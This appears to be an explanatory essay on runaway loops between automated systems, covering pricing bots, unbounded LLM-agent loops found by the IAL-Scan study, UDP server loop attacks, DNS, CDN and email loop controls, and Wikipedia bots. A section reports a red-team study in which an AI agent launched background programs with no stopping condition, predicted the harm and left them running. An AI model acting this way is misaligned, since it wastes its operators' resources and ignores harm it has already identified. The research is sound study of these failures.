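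Such a reply presumably arrives soon in most cases, which is why the code works, but the function doesn't guarantee it and sets no limit on tool requests, rounds or time. Its "break" instruction ends only the handling of tool requests within one reply, so the outer loop continues.

Each round also costs more than the last, because every call includes the whole conversation so far. If each round adds as much text as the first call contained, 100 calls process 5,050 times as much text as the first. A turn limit elsewhere in the program might not help, because the rest of the code treats the whole loop as a single request to the model and would count it as one turn.

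Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that searches for this pattern by static analysis, examining source code without running it. It translates programs written with eight common agent frameworks into a single format that describes their model calls, tool calls, loops, stored text and limits. From this it builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others, including links that a framework creates implicitly. It then looks for groups of steps that can lead back to themselves and either cost money or make the stored text grow.

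For each such path, IAL-Scan identifies what decides whether the loop continues and checks whether a limit covers the path. A limit counts only if it applies to the repeated path or to a part of the program that contains the whole path. Suppose an agent may take at most five turns, but a second program evaluates its answer and restarts it whenever the answer is poor. The five-turn limit covers only the inner loop, so the outer loop could run forever. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit. IAL-Scan also distinguishes missing limits from ones that are weak, disabled, ineffective or bypassed.

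Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 code repositories. The static analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model, GPT-5.5, discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers read the code of each and confirmed 68 (91.9 per cent) as failures, spread across 47 projects. In the six false alarms, the loop did have a limit, but it was hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

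The confirmed failures include 17 cases of unlimited retries, 16 of unlimited tool requests and 14 conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In one of these failures, when the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds a message asking for a real reply and tries again, with no limit on attempts. The frameworks mostly offer suitable limits, but developers omitted them or placed them where they did not cover the loop.

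The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of those scanned, but this is a minimum rather than an estimate of how common the problem is. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues gave the code to two general-purpose systems based on language models, reviewed the extra alerts and found seven more failures. This comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so nobody knows how many failures the other 6,285 contain. The tool reads only Python, and its language-model filter gave different results in three runs on the same candidates, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

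That inconsistency also makes the bounds check hard to judge. With the check switched off, IAL-Scan produced 70 alerts, 60 of them correct. The third ordinary run, with the check switched on, gave the same figures. Bound coverage is a sound idea, but this experiment can't show how much it improved the results.

The study counts a case as confirmed when two people have read the code and found no effective limit, so it does not measure how often these agents have actually run away. It also examines one project's source code at a time. Even perfect static analysis of each project separately would miss a loop in which two companies' agents answer each other's messages, because each program may look like an ordinary message handler and neither repository contains the path that joins them.

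### Limits set by a platform

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce limits over the whole feedback path by default, rather than leave them optional for developers. Some platforms already do something similar, because both halves of a loop run on their systems.

AWS gives the example of a Lambda function that takes messages from one queue, processes them and should put the results in a second queue. Because of a misconfiguration, it puts them back in the first queue, and each result starts the function again. Lambda now attaches a count to the event and raises it every time the event leads to another run. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next one. Runs started by other events continue as normal.

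AWS (2023) introduced the feature for loops between Lambda and two messaging services, SQS and SNS. It has since added the storage service S3 and an event service, and on 31 August 2026 AWS (2026) extended the protection to all its commercial regions. The protection is on by default, but customers can turn it off for functions that are meant to call themselves. The protection fails if the loop passes through a service that does not carry the count, such as the database DynamoDB, or if the function uses an old version of Amazon's programming tools. The count may also have the same weakness as the telephone hop limit. If a function writes two messages for each one it receives, and each message carries its own count, a limit of 16 still allows about 65,000 runs.

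GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has a stricter rule for workflows, the automated jobs that run when something changes in a repository. Each workflow can use a temporary credential, or token, that GitHub issues for the repository. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that events created with this token generally do not start further workflows, which is in effect a hop limit of one. A workflow that runs whenever someone adds code, and that uses the token to add code itself, therefore runs once and stops.

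Such a tight limit also blocks some things that people want. In a forum post titled *Action that opens a PR not trigger another workflow*, a user describes a workflow that opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code. The user expected this to start a second workflow, but it didn't. GitHub once listed only one exception, for events sent specifically to start a workflow. Now, when a workflow opens or updates a pull request, GitHub also creates new runs, but they don't start until a person with permission to change the repository approves them. Users who want workflows to start each other automatically can use a personal token instead, but GitHub's rule then no longer protects them.

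In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, an automatic halt paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, even though the large selling program that regulators blamed kept running for more than five minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to place and change orders. CME could pause trading for everyone at once because they were all trading on its system.

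### What remains after a bound takes effect

A limit caps the damage a loop can do but does not remove the loop. When Lambda blocks a chain of runs, the faulty code remains, and the next new message starts another chain. A function that should run 1,000 times a day may run 16,000 times. That is far better than running without limit, but a bill 16 times too high may attract less attention than one that empties the account. AWS therefore tells customers to block the function or disconnect it from its trigger, then correct the code.

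The $200 ceiling would similarly have stopped both booksellers' prices from rising, but the loop gain below the ceiling would still have been 1.2684. If profnath had then cut its price by hand to $106.23, as it did in April 2011, the price would have been back at $200 three days later.

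## Systems that cannot recognise each other

The third proposed feature of runaway loops is mutual invisibility, which means that both systems lack the right information about each other. With that information, a seller's program might not need a $200 ceiling, though the ceiling works without it.

Mutual invisibility covers three gaps that can occur separately. A system may lack information about whether its counterparty is automated, whether the counterparty is reacting to it, or what rule the counterparty follows. Here, a system has a piece of information only if that information can affect its behaviour, so a name in a log file that the system never reads does not count.

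Two automatic email responders typically cannot detect that the other is automated, so each treats the other's message as if a person had written it. The robotaxis that honked at others in their own fleet had the same problem. It matters little for internet servers, which deal almost entirely with other programs. Their problems arise when a server cannot identify an incoming message as a reply to one of its own.

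The booksellers' programs read each other's prices every day, but neither had the other's multiplier or any information that the other's price was moving in response to its own. A note on the web page saying that software had set the price would have changed nothing, because both rules used only the price itself.

Anyone who knows the counterparty's complete rule can usually work out the rest, since the rule includes its inputs. The reverse is not true, and a seller may be sure that a rival uses pricing software without knowing whether that software tracks this book.

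### Servers that answer errors with errors

Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, searched the internet for pairs of servers that would answer each other forever. They looked at services that use UDP, which sends packets of data without first setting up a connection. A UDP server normally replies to whatever sender address a packet carries, and an attacker can forge that address.

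Suppose servers A and B both answer any message they cannot interpret with an error message. An attacker sends A one malformed packet that gives B's address as the sender's. A sends an error to B, which cannot interpret it and sends an error back. The exchange then continues without the attacker. The forged packet is the trigger, and the two error routines are the sustaining effect. *Loop DoS*, a summary from the researchers' institute, CISPA, states that even the attacker cannot stop the exchange once it has begun.

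Routers enforce a hop limit on internet packets. But every error message is a new packet with a fresh count, so the limit never stops a loop of error messages. The hop limit on phone calls failed in the same way when an intermediary reset the count.

In the simplest loop, system A replies to a message and system B answers that reply by sending the original message again. Cycles can also be longer. In an example Pan and colleagues use to explain their method, one server answers an ordinary reply with "not implemented", the other responds with "format error", the first responds with "server failure", and the second responds with an ordinary reply, which restarts the cycle. Two servers can therefore loop even if neither sends the same message twice in a row.

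Since each message usually produces one reply, the exchange continues without growing. An attacker can still do a lot of damage by starting many loops at once, for example between servers on opposite sides of the same network link. Some servers send several replies to one message, including about 1,900 that ran Chargen, an old service that sends back arbitrary characters. Most servers of this kind sent two to nine replies, but a few sent hundreds. Loops between them can grow as fast as those between forking phone proxies.

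### How the researchers found the pairs

About 1.4 million servers for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, answered the researchers' first messages. These servers could form more than 900 billion pairs, too many to test directly. Pan and colleagues instead learned how each server behaved on its own, then calculated which pairs would loop if connected.

They first wrote up to 30 test messages for each of the main protocols, mostly errors, replies and malformed requests that a server should ignore. They wrote these by hand because randomly generated messages might have crashed other people's machines. Many servers answered anyway. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning, so that two DNS replies that differed only in an identification number went into the same group. This reduced nearly 328,000 different DNS replies to 90 groups common enough to pursue.

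Next, they sent up to five examples from each group to every server and recorded which group each answer belonged to. They learned, for instance, that a certain server answers "format error" with "server failure". They drew the results as a graph, with a point for each group of messages and an arrow from one group to another wherever some servers answer the first with the second. A closed path of arrows showed which servers could loop.

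Finally, they tested a sample of 100 pairs for each closed path. They placed their own machine between the servers in each pair to relay each message, at no more than three packets a second. A pair counted as a loop if it exchanged more than 25 packets, at which point the machine stopped forwarding. All of this took place between 5 and 10 January 2024.

The table gives the results for DNS and two other widely used protocols. NTP synchronises computers' clocks, and TFTP transfers files without requiring users to identify themselves.

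| Protocol | Servers that answered | Servers in a possible loop | Sampled pairs that looped | Estimated usable servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 1,366,247 | 140,334 | 70.1% | 98,374 |
| NTP | 1,626,754 | 86,469 | 95.2% | 82,318 |
| TFTP | 148,676 | 22,518 | 84.5% | 19,027 |

Pan and colleagues also found about 124,000 servers running six protocols from 1983: Chargen, Echo, Time, Daytime, Active Users and Quote of the Day. Most of these answer any message, and the researchers found them by sending the single letter "a". Any two can in principle form a loop, and between 40 and 88 per cent of sampled pairs did, depending on the protocol. They estimate that attackers could use about 296,000 servers in total, which CISPA rounds to 300,000.

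The estimate is rough and may be too low. Pan and colleagues multiplied the number of servers by the share of pairs that looped, but a pair fails if either of its servers fails. If 70 per cent of pairs work and servers fail independently, about 84 per cent of servers work. Many failures were due to servers that had become unreachable since the earlier scan. The handwritten messages will also have missed some loops.

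Tens of thousands of the DNS cases involve equipment that no message was addressed to. The two largest DNS cycles covered 98,669 addresses, 90 per cent of them in Iran. Pan and colleagues attribute the Iranian cases to censorship equipment that injects a false reply when it detects a message about a blocked website, even if that message is a reply. In three blocks of Iranian addresses, 98.3 per cent appeared to answer, but only 5.6 per cent were on a list of known DNS servers. A server abroad would appear to be exchanging messages with an Iranian machine that might not run DNS at all. Two addresses inside Iran probably would not loop with each other, because their messages never cross the border, where such equipment is usually installed.

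### The rule against answering an error with an error

The designers of these protocols foresaw part of the problem. Under an old internet rule, a system must not answer an error message with another. Under the 1992 standard for TFTP, systems do not acknowledge error messages, and Pan and colleagues report that under the DNS and NTP standards, servers should also not reply to errors or to other servers' responses. Yet all nine TFTP cycles and all twelve NTP cycles they found consist of error messages.

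Some of the NTP servers probably run software with a flaw that a public notice described in 2009. Versions of the popular program ntpd before 4.2.6 reply to certain error messages with error messages of their own. The flaw does no harm until an affected server communicates with another that behaves the same way, so the server's operator may have had no reason to update.

According to Pan and colleagues, following the rule would remove the vast majority of the loops. But a server can follow it only if it can recognise an error message. In a laboratory test, the researchers connected a DNS server to a TFTP server. The DNS server treated a TFTP error as a malformed DNS message and returned a DNS error. The TFTP server treated that message as malformed because it contained an unknown error code, and returned a TFTP error. Neither server could parse the other's format, so the exchange continued.

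Pan and colleagues therefore recommend that servers stay silent when they receive anything malformed. This works across protocols because the server does not have to identify the sender or the message. But error messages help engineers find faults, and some protocols do not work properly without them.

Another remedy uses the port numbers in every UDP packet. The source port indicates which program on a machine sent the packet. Clients normally send from temporary ports, while servers use fixed ones, such as 53 for DNS. A packet sent from one fixed server port to another has probably come from a server, so the recipient can drop it. Pan and colleagues call this an elegant and easy fix, but it would block some legitimate traffic. For example, ntpd by default uses its fixed port to exchange certain messages with other time servers.

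Rate limits are less reliable against these loops, as they are against others that persist without growing. A slow DNS loop may stay below the limit, and an attacker can restart a stopped loop with one packet. Network operators can also give the six old protocols low priority, so routers drop their packets first when a link is congested.

The researchers began notifying manufacturers and network operators in December 2023. By February 2024, Broadcom, Honeywell, Mikrotik, Brother and Microsoft had confirmed that some of their products were vulnerable. Discontinued Cisco routers and Zyxel firewalls are probably vulnerable too. When CISPA published its summary, the researchers knew of no attack that had used these loops.

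### Labels on automatic email

Email has no equivalent of a port number that separates programs from people, so a sending program has to mark its messages as automated. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) recommends that an automatic reply carry a header field (a line of information that mail programs read) called Auto-Submitted, with the value "auto-replied". It also recommends that a responder should not answer any message in which this field has a value other than "no".

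Suppose that two people are on holiday and both have automatic responders. If the first responder labels its reply and the second does not answer labelled messages, the exchange ends there. But if the first follows the standard fully and the second neither labels its replies nor checks for labels, the exchange continues, because the second answers the labelled message and the first answers the unlabelled one. This label therefore protects a responder only if the other responder sends it or obeys it.

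Moore also recommends that a holiday notice go to the same sender at most once in several days, with seven days as the default. One responder can apply this bound alone. It ends the exchange because the responder drops the extra reply instead of delaying it, so the other side has nothing to answer. The recommendation does not cover responders that provide a service, such as a calendar that takes bookings by email, since the same customer may have good reason to write twice in a day.

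Mail programs used and interpreted an earlier label, a field called Precedence, in so many ways that Moore recommends no particular response to it. Moore allows the word "Auto:" in a subject line as a hint for human readers but warns against having software rely on it, partly because mail programs may translate it into other languages.

An early draft of the Auto-Submitted field, circulated through the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, also included a loop count. In one version the count went down and the sender was responsible for controlling the loop, but in the next it went up and the recipient was responsible. Even software that supports the finished standard may leave it optional. For example, namtuk customers can switch the feature on or off, according to a namtuk help page.

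### Labels on web requests

A content delivery network, or CDN, is a group of servers that sits between a website and its visitors and passes on requests it cannot answer itself. Some websites use several CDNs, to save money or to have a spare if one fails. A mistake in the forwarding rules can then send a request from one CDN to another and back to the first. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019) explain in *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* that such mistakes are easy to make and hard to trace because several parties may manage parts of the configuration.

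A customer can also create the loop deliberately, using an ordinary paid service to make the CDNs exhaust each other's resources. Chen and colleagues described this attack in 2016, and Pan and colleagues summarise it as malicious customers manipulating the forwarding process within one CDN or between several.

Ludin and colleagues, who worked for the content delivery network (CDN) companies Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare, propose a header field called CDN-Loop. Each CDN adds its name to the field before passing a request on. If a CDN receives a request that already carries its name, the request has been there before, and the CDN can stop it. Proxies for internet phone calls similarly add a code to requests and check incoming requests for it.

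This label provides different information from email's Auto-Submitted label, which indicates that a program wrote the message but not whether the recipient was involved. A CDN normally receives its requests from machines, so it needs to detect whether its own output has come back.

The two labels also need different kinds of cooperation. If CDN A adds its name to the field and CDN B forwards the request unchanged, A can recognise the request when it returns, even if B has never adopted the standard. Most software leaves unfamiliar fields alone. But if B removes the field, A treats every return as a new request. Ludin and colleagues therefore say that CDNs must not let customers change or remove it. Attackers can still use a CDN that allows this against all the others, including those that follow the standard.

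Web requests already had a field, Via, for detecting loops. CDNs do not use it for this because some servers use Via for other purposes and switch off certain features when they see it. A CDN that added Via to prevent a rare loop might have slowed or broken ordinary requests.

Anyone who sends a request can write names in its CDN-Loop field, so the names don't prove that the request passed through those CDNs. If a CDN rejected every request that carried its own name, an attacker who could add that name to other people's requests could block those requests. Ludin and colleagues note that a CDN could sign the field cryptographically, but their standard does not define how. The field can also reveal which CDNs a website uses, and some customers may prefer to keep that private.

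A system can sometimes detect a loop without any label by holding its own output steady and checking whether its input settles. Profnath's program could have done this without bordeebook's help by pausing its price changes. A single pause could mislead, because a rival may stop changing its price for unrelated reasons, but several pauses with the same result would be good evidence.

### Identification of AI agents

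AI agents can write emails and chat messages that read like a person's, which makes it harder to tell programs from people. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that the initiative's priority areas for standardisation include agent identity, authorisation and security.

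A standard for agent identity would face the same difficulties as email and CDN labels, which other systems can remove, forge or ignore. To expose a loop, the label would also need to show whether the agent was answering one of the recipient's own messages, not just that an AI agent wrote the message.

Agents can misread a label too. Shapira and colleagues ran agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives language models memory, tools and messaging accounts. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. In one test, an agent called Flux read messages that were correctly labelled with its own user ID, but concluded that a second copy of itself had written them.

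### Four attempts to make agents loop

That test was one of four in which a researcher who did not own the agents tried to draw them into endless activity. Shapira and colleagues designed the tests after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent called Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, then reported that the files were stable and stopped. The request included a stopping condition, and the agent applied it sensibly.

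The second request was designed to create a loop. Ash was to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file for changes, so each check would create a new change to find. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, conflicts between the programs and difficulty shutting them down. It left the programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

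On the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their recent projects, and Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux. It began posting its source code in the chat to compare itself with its supposed twin. Ash correctly wrote that Flux was "reading their own messages", but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

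In the fourth, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The conversation went on for about an hour before the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going.

The fourth attempt is the best test of whether recognition is enough, because each agent could identify the other as an agent and see that it was answering its messages. Both had received the same instruction, so each probably had enough information to predict what the other would do. The conversation still lasted an hour because the instruction to reply included no stopping point. The agents eventually ended it, and their understanding of the situation may have helped, but the report does not explain what prompted them.

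Shapira and colleagues originally wrote that this conversation lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) and continued until the owner intervened. Even that would have been slow, at fewer than 300 tokens an hour. In their later web report, they say that it lasted about one hour on 8 February and that the agents ended it themselves. They omit the token count and don't explain the change. A companion page, Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions*, collects corrections that people proposed after checking the paper against the agents' logs. Such a check could plausibly explain the change, but nothing confirms this. The one-hour figure is the better one to use.

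Each attempt took place once, with agents that ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that failures can happen, not to measure how often. Still, Ash twice described a problem accurately and did nothing about it. Nobody had asked it to fix either problem. An agent that can recognise a loop also needs an instruction or goal that leads it to end the loop.

That instruction can be simple. In the same study, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered. The researchers asked it to devise a way to track its replies, and finally told it to respond only to unread messages. Like Moore's seven-day limit, this rule works without any information about who is at the other end.

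### Giving each program the other's formula

Suppose each bookseller's program had known the other's formula from the start. To use it, profnath's program would need to calculate the loop gain and treat a result above one as a warning. If it only stored bordeebook's formula and kept undercutting the latest price, it would behave exactly as before.

Nothing in either formula indicates that a rising price is a problem. To detect the problem, the program needs something from its operator, such as an estimate of what a buyer would pay or the goal of selling the book. It also needs permission to depart from its usual rule, and another rule to use instead.

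With those additions, profnath's program could easily have ended the spiral by fixing its price at, say, $100. Bordeebook's price would then have settled too. As long as these were the only two sellers, bordeebook's markup made profnath the cheaper one whatever it charged, so profnath gained nothing by tracking bordeebook's price.

Bordeebook's position is more awkward if, as Eisen guessed, it did not have the book and needed a margin to buy profnath's copy. Any margin will disappear within a day, because profnath's formula always raises its price to just below bordeebook's. Bordeebook could end the spiral by keeping its price fixed, but it would then lose money on a sale after paying for postage. Its program might do better to wait for profnath to stop first. Bordeebook could instead withdraw the listing, but that is a business decision that a formula cannot settle.

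The exchanged formulas would also go out of date as soon as either program acted on them. Once profnath's program fixed its price at $100, bordeebook's program would be working from the wrong formula. The programs would have to announce every rule change, and each would need some reason to rely on the other's announcements. Two competitors that told each other how they set their prices might also have to justify doing so to a competition authority.

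## Interactions that nobody is responsible for

The fourth proposed feature is that nobody is responsible for the interaction between the systems. Either bookseller could have ended the price spiral by fixing its own price, and anyone with a web browser could see both prices, but it was nobody's job to deal with the two together.

A party owns an interaction if it sees both sides, is answerable for the interaction and can stop it. Seeing both sides means having enough information about each system to recognise that they form a loop. Monitoring one system rarely provides this, because the other system's output looks like ordinary traffic or an ordinary price. A party is answerable if people harmed by the interaction can complain to it, and a law, contract or rule obliges it to respond. It can stop the interaction if it can break the feedback path or impose a limit without anyone else's permission.

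Eisen worked out both pricing rules in the booksellers' loop but could change neither. Profnath and bordeebook could each have stopped the spiral, but each was responsible only for its own listing. Amazon hosted both listings and could presumably have removed either, though it had no obvious duty to police an absurd price for one book. Nobody was responsible for the interaction between the two listings, so prices kept rising until one of the sellers apparently noticed.

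### Two misconfigured domains in New Zealand

Repair is harder when the three powers belong to companies that have little to do with each other. DNS, the system for looking up website names, uses two kinds of server. Authoritative servers hold the official records for a domain, or for a whole ending such as .nz. Recursive resolvers look up those records for users. Internet providers run resolvers for their customers, and companies such as Google run public ones. When a resolver queries the .nz servers about a New Zealand website, they direct it to the name server that holds that website's records.

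Suppose the records for example.org name cat.example.com as its name server, and the records for example.com name mouse.example.org. To find any address in example.org, a resolver first needs the address of cat.example.com. Only mouse.example.org can supply that, but the resolver needs cat.example.com to find mouse.example.org, so the lookup can never succeed. A well-designed resolver gives up and stores the failure for a while. Other resolvers keep sending the same few queries to the authoritative servers for .org and .com, which correctly answer each one with another referral.

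*TsuNAME vulnerability and DDoS against DNS* (Moura, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes what this flaw did in New Zealand. On 1 February 2020, a configuration error left two .nz domains pointing at each other. Daily traffic at the .nz servers rose by 50 per cent, from 800 million queries to 1.2 billion. The servers handled the load, and the .nz operators corrected the records by hand on 17 February. By then the servers had received 4.07 billion queries for the two domains. Google's network sent 99.99 per cent of these, and 579 other networks sent 324,000 between them.

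This looked like endless looping inside Google's resolvers, but Google's engineers could not reproduce that, as Moura, Castro and colleagues (2021) report in *TsuNAME*, the peer-reviewed paper on the case. They found that one lookup of such a domain led to about ten queries and then a failure, which is within the limits that DNS standards set. Many client programs responded to the failure by trying again. Google's resolvers had not stored the failure, so each new attempt led to another ten queries. The result resembled a retry storm, except that the clients, the resolvers and the authoritative servers had different operators:

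| Party | Part in the loop | What it could see | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the two domains | Published the faulty records | Failed lookups of their own domains | The records |
| Operators of client programs | Retried failed lookups | Their own failures | Their own retries |
| Google | Turned each retry into about ten queries | Retries coming in and queries going out | How its resolvers handled failures |
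| Operators of the .nz servers | Received the extra traffic | Google's queries, but not the clients behind them | The records, in this case by hand |

Google could see the loop most clearly and make the most lasting fix. But the extra load fell on the .nz servers, so Google presumably had little reason to look for it.

Operators of authoritative servers do not always correct faulty records themselves. In 2019, two popular domains under a European country's top-level domain pointed at each other, and traffic to the top-level domain's servers grew tenfold. The surge lasted from about seven in the evening until eleven the next morning, when the domain owner fixed the records after the registry got in touch. Another operator made the problem worse by limiting how many answers each client address could receive per second. Google's resolvers responded by switching from UDP to TCP, which makes more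 work for the server because it sets up a connection first.

A loop can last much longer if the people who can see it do not recognize it. In May 2020 the owner of an old .nl domain made the same mistake. The domain had received fewer than 300 queries a day, but by 8 June it was receiving 27 million. Three long surges over the following months averaged 42 million queries a day, and the last went on for 43 days. Moura and colleagues found the domain with a tool they had written to search for such records, and told the owner on 4 December. The owner quickly corrected the records, and traffic fell back to about 300 queries a day.

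To measure the amplification, the researchers set up two faulty domains. About 9,700 measuring devices around the world looked up a name through their local resolvers, sending 18,715 queries in all. The authoritative servers received about 8 million, some 435 times as many. The devices stopped after half an hour, but 574 resolvers in 37 networks carried on for another five hours, until the researchers switched their servers off. Most of the remaining queries soon stopped. The servers' operator could stop the loop this way, but a national registry that did the same would make every domain under its country code unreachable.

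Some of these resolvers did loop by themselves. Moura and colleagues traced one to a German network. After a single lookup, it sent about 36,000 queries, repeating the same pair every 0.9 seconds for more than three hours.

Correcting a pair of records ends only the loop between them. An attacker could register hundreds of domains that point at each other and would not correct them, so a lasting fix has to come from the resolvers' operators. After the researchers contacted Google, it began storing the failures, and a repeat of the experiments confirmed that far fewer queries got through. Cisco fixed its public service, OpenDNS, in April 2021. The researchers also notified the operators of the ten networks that had sent the most traffic of this kind in their experiments. Three replied, and two of those were running very old software that they planned to update.

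The researchers temporarily did part of an owner's job by combining records from the authoritative side with experiments on the resolvers, which let them see both halves of the loop. But they could not order anyone to change anything, and seven of the ten networks did not answer.

### Three arrangements for AI agents

Companies that connect AI agents face the same division of powers. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared a framework for this problem for the Australian government and published it in August 2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

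Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can apply every control. It can log the whole chain of messages, require agents to use fixed formats, cap their resource use, test the assembled system and shut it down. If one agent has started others, the organisation can make a shutdown signal reach them all. Somebody in the organisation can then hold all three powers, provided they have been given the job.

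Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework, such as the terms of an online marketplace. Each can still limit its own agents' permissions and require human approval for large commitments. The framework can require members to test their systems together, share monitoring data and settle disputes by an agreed process. Whoever runs the common infrastructure can enforce message formats, ration a shared resource or automatically pause activity that passes a threshold.

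Open environments have no central authority. An organisation can restrict its own agents and treat every counterparty as untrusted. Anything more depends on voluntary standards and on public infrastructure that participants build together. Resolvers and authoritative servers largely work this way. They follow common standards, but the .nz operators could not instruct Google to store failures.

An organisation may also lose sole governance of a system without intending to. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes a program that the organisation does not govern.

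Runaway loops are an example of what Reid and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, which they introduce under federated governance. They say these dynamics are more likely when many agents react to the same signal at once, when competition rewards more aggressive strategies, and when agents are connected through a shared environment or because one agent's output is another's input. This third condition applies whether or not the agents model each other, so it covers the booksellers' programs. For failures that arise through a shared environment, such as a market, Reid and colleagues place most of the effective controls with the framework, because no single agent can observe the whole system.

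A related difficulty is that each organisation's logs, identity systems and monitoring stay on its own side of the boundary, and nothing joins them by default. Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure a broken attribution chain. If profnath and bordeebook had each kept a perfect log, each log would have recorded a program correctly applying its own pricing rule. Only someone who matched the times in both logs could have calculated the loop gain. Such matching is easy for prices on a web page but much harder for private messages between two companies' agents, especially if the agents have no lasting identifiers.

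Even joined records may not show which agent caused the harm. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of which was decisive. In such cases, only the whole group of agents can count as the cause. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that an organisation decide in advance who will be accountable, for example by role, so that accountability does not depend on finding an agent at fault.

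The three arrangements are an analytical framework. Reid and colleagues drew on published research and consultations with companies, and did not measure how often loops form under each arrangement. They present their controls as a selection that could work in principle, and note that data on real failures of AI agents remain scarce. In mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected several agents on purpose.

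Their warning that some failures lie beyond any single organisation's controls also needs qualifying, because one operator can often stop a loop alone, as Google did with most of the .nz problem. But that operator may need the other side's help to discover the loop, and a reason to act if somebody else suffers the damage.

### Bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's bots, programs that edit pages automatically, have many operators who work under common rules. On the English edition, a committee called the Bot Approvals Group must approve each bot for a specific task before it may edit articles. The group can withdraw its approval if the operator doesn't respond to complaints. Each page has a public edit history, and any of about 1,250 administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. All three powers therefore exist, but different people hold them.

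Tsvetkova and colleagues reported frequent fights between bots in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), a study of Wikipedia edits from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, in which one bot undid another's edit and restored an earlier version of the page. They concluded that even bots built with good intentions could end up continually undoing each other's edits, and thought the likely cause was that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. If so, common rules had done little to make anyone responsible for how the bots interacted.

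In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) rebuilt the data for seven language editions, extended them to 2016 and examined what the bots had been doing. They found 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another on an article. In 93.9 per cent of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other in return. Another 4.5 per cent belonged to exchanges with one revert on each side, and only 1.48 per cent to longer ones. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old.

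Routine upkeep of links and redirects accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts. A redirect is a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the article. In February 2009 an editor changed the punctuation in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor changed the title back, and a bot called DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the earlier version of the redirect page, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot. Both bots ran the same code for the same purpose, and each had responded to a person's decision. The exchange would have ended as soon as people stopped renaming the article, so it was not a runaway loop.

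The largest apparent attack was also planned. In March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 edits that other bots had made to the English edition. It was removing links between language editions, which a new central database had made redundant. The Bot Approvals Group had approved the task beforehand.

Common rules did not prevent all loops between bots. In two cases, the same pair of bots each reverted the other 41 times on one article. The number of long exchanges is also an imperfect measure of loops, since some were harmless. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page and another removes it when the lock expires, so the two can appear to be fighting on a page that administrators often lock.

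The reanalysis is convincing about what most of the reverts were, but its percentages do not apply exactly to the original study, because the removal of redundant links after 2012 added many unanswered reverts to the later data. Geiger and Halfaker were also long-standing Wikipedia contributors who had worked for the foundation that runs it, which helped them interpret the edits but gave them a stake in the answer. There is no comparable Wikipedia without an approval process, so nobody can tell how many loops the process prevented. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that stronger bot policies may be one reason quick reverts became less common over the years.

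### One owner and a fourteen-hour outage

AWS owned all the components that failed in its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began with the programs that maintain the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails.

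That evening one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the database's main regional address, the check was out of date. A second Enactor had meanwhile applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second Enactor then deleted that old plan. This left the database with no addresses and its records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them. The database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

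A loop formed only during the recovery. Until then, the programs had interfered with each other once. AWS rents out virtual machines through a service called EC2, whose management software keeps a lease, a regularly renewed claim, on each physical server. The software needs the database to renew leases, so many had expired during the outage. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue as new work. This was a metastable failure because the backlog kept the overload going after the database was working again.

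AWS acknowledges that it had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

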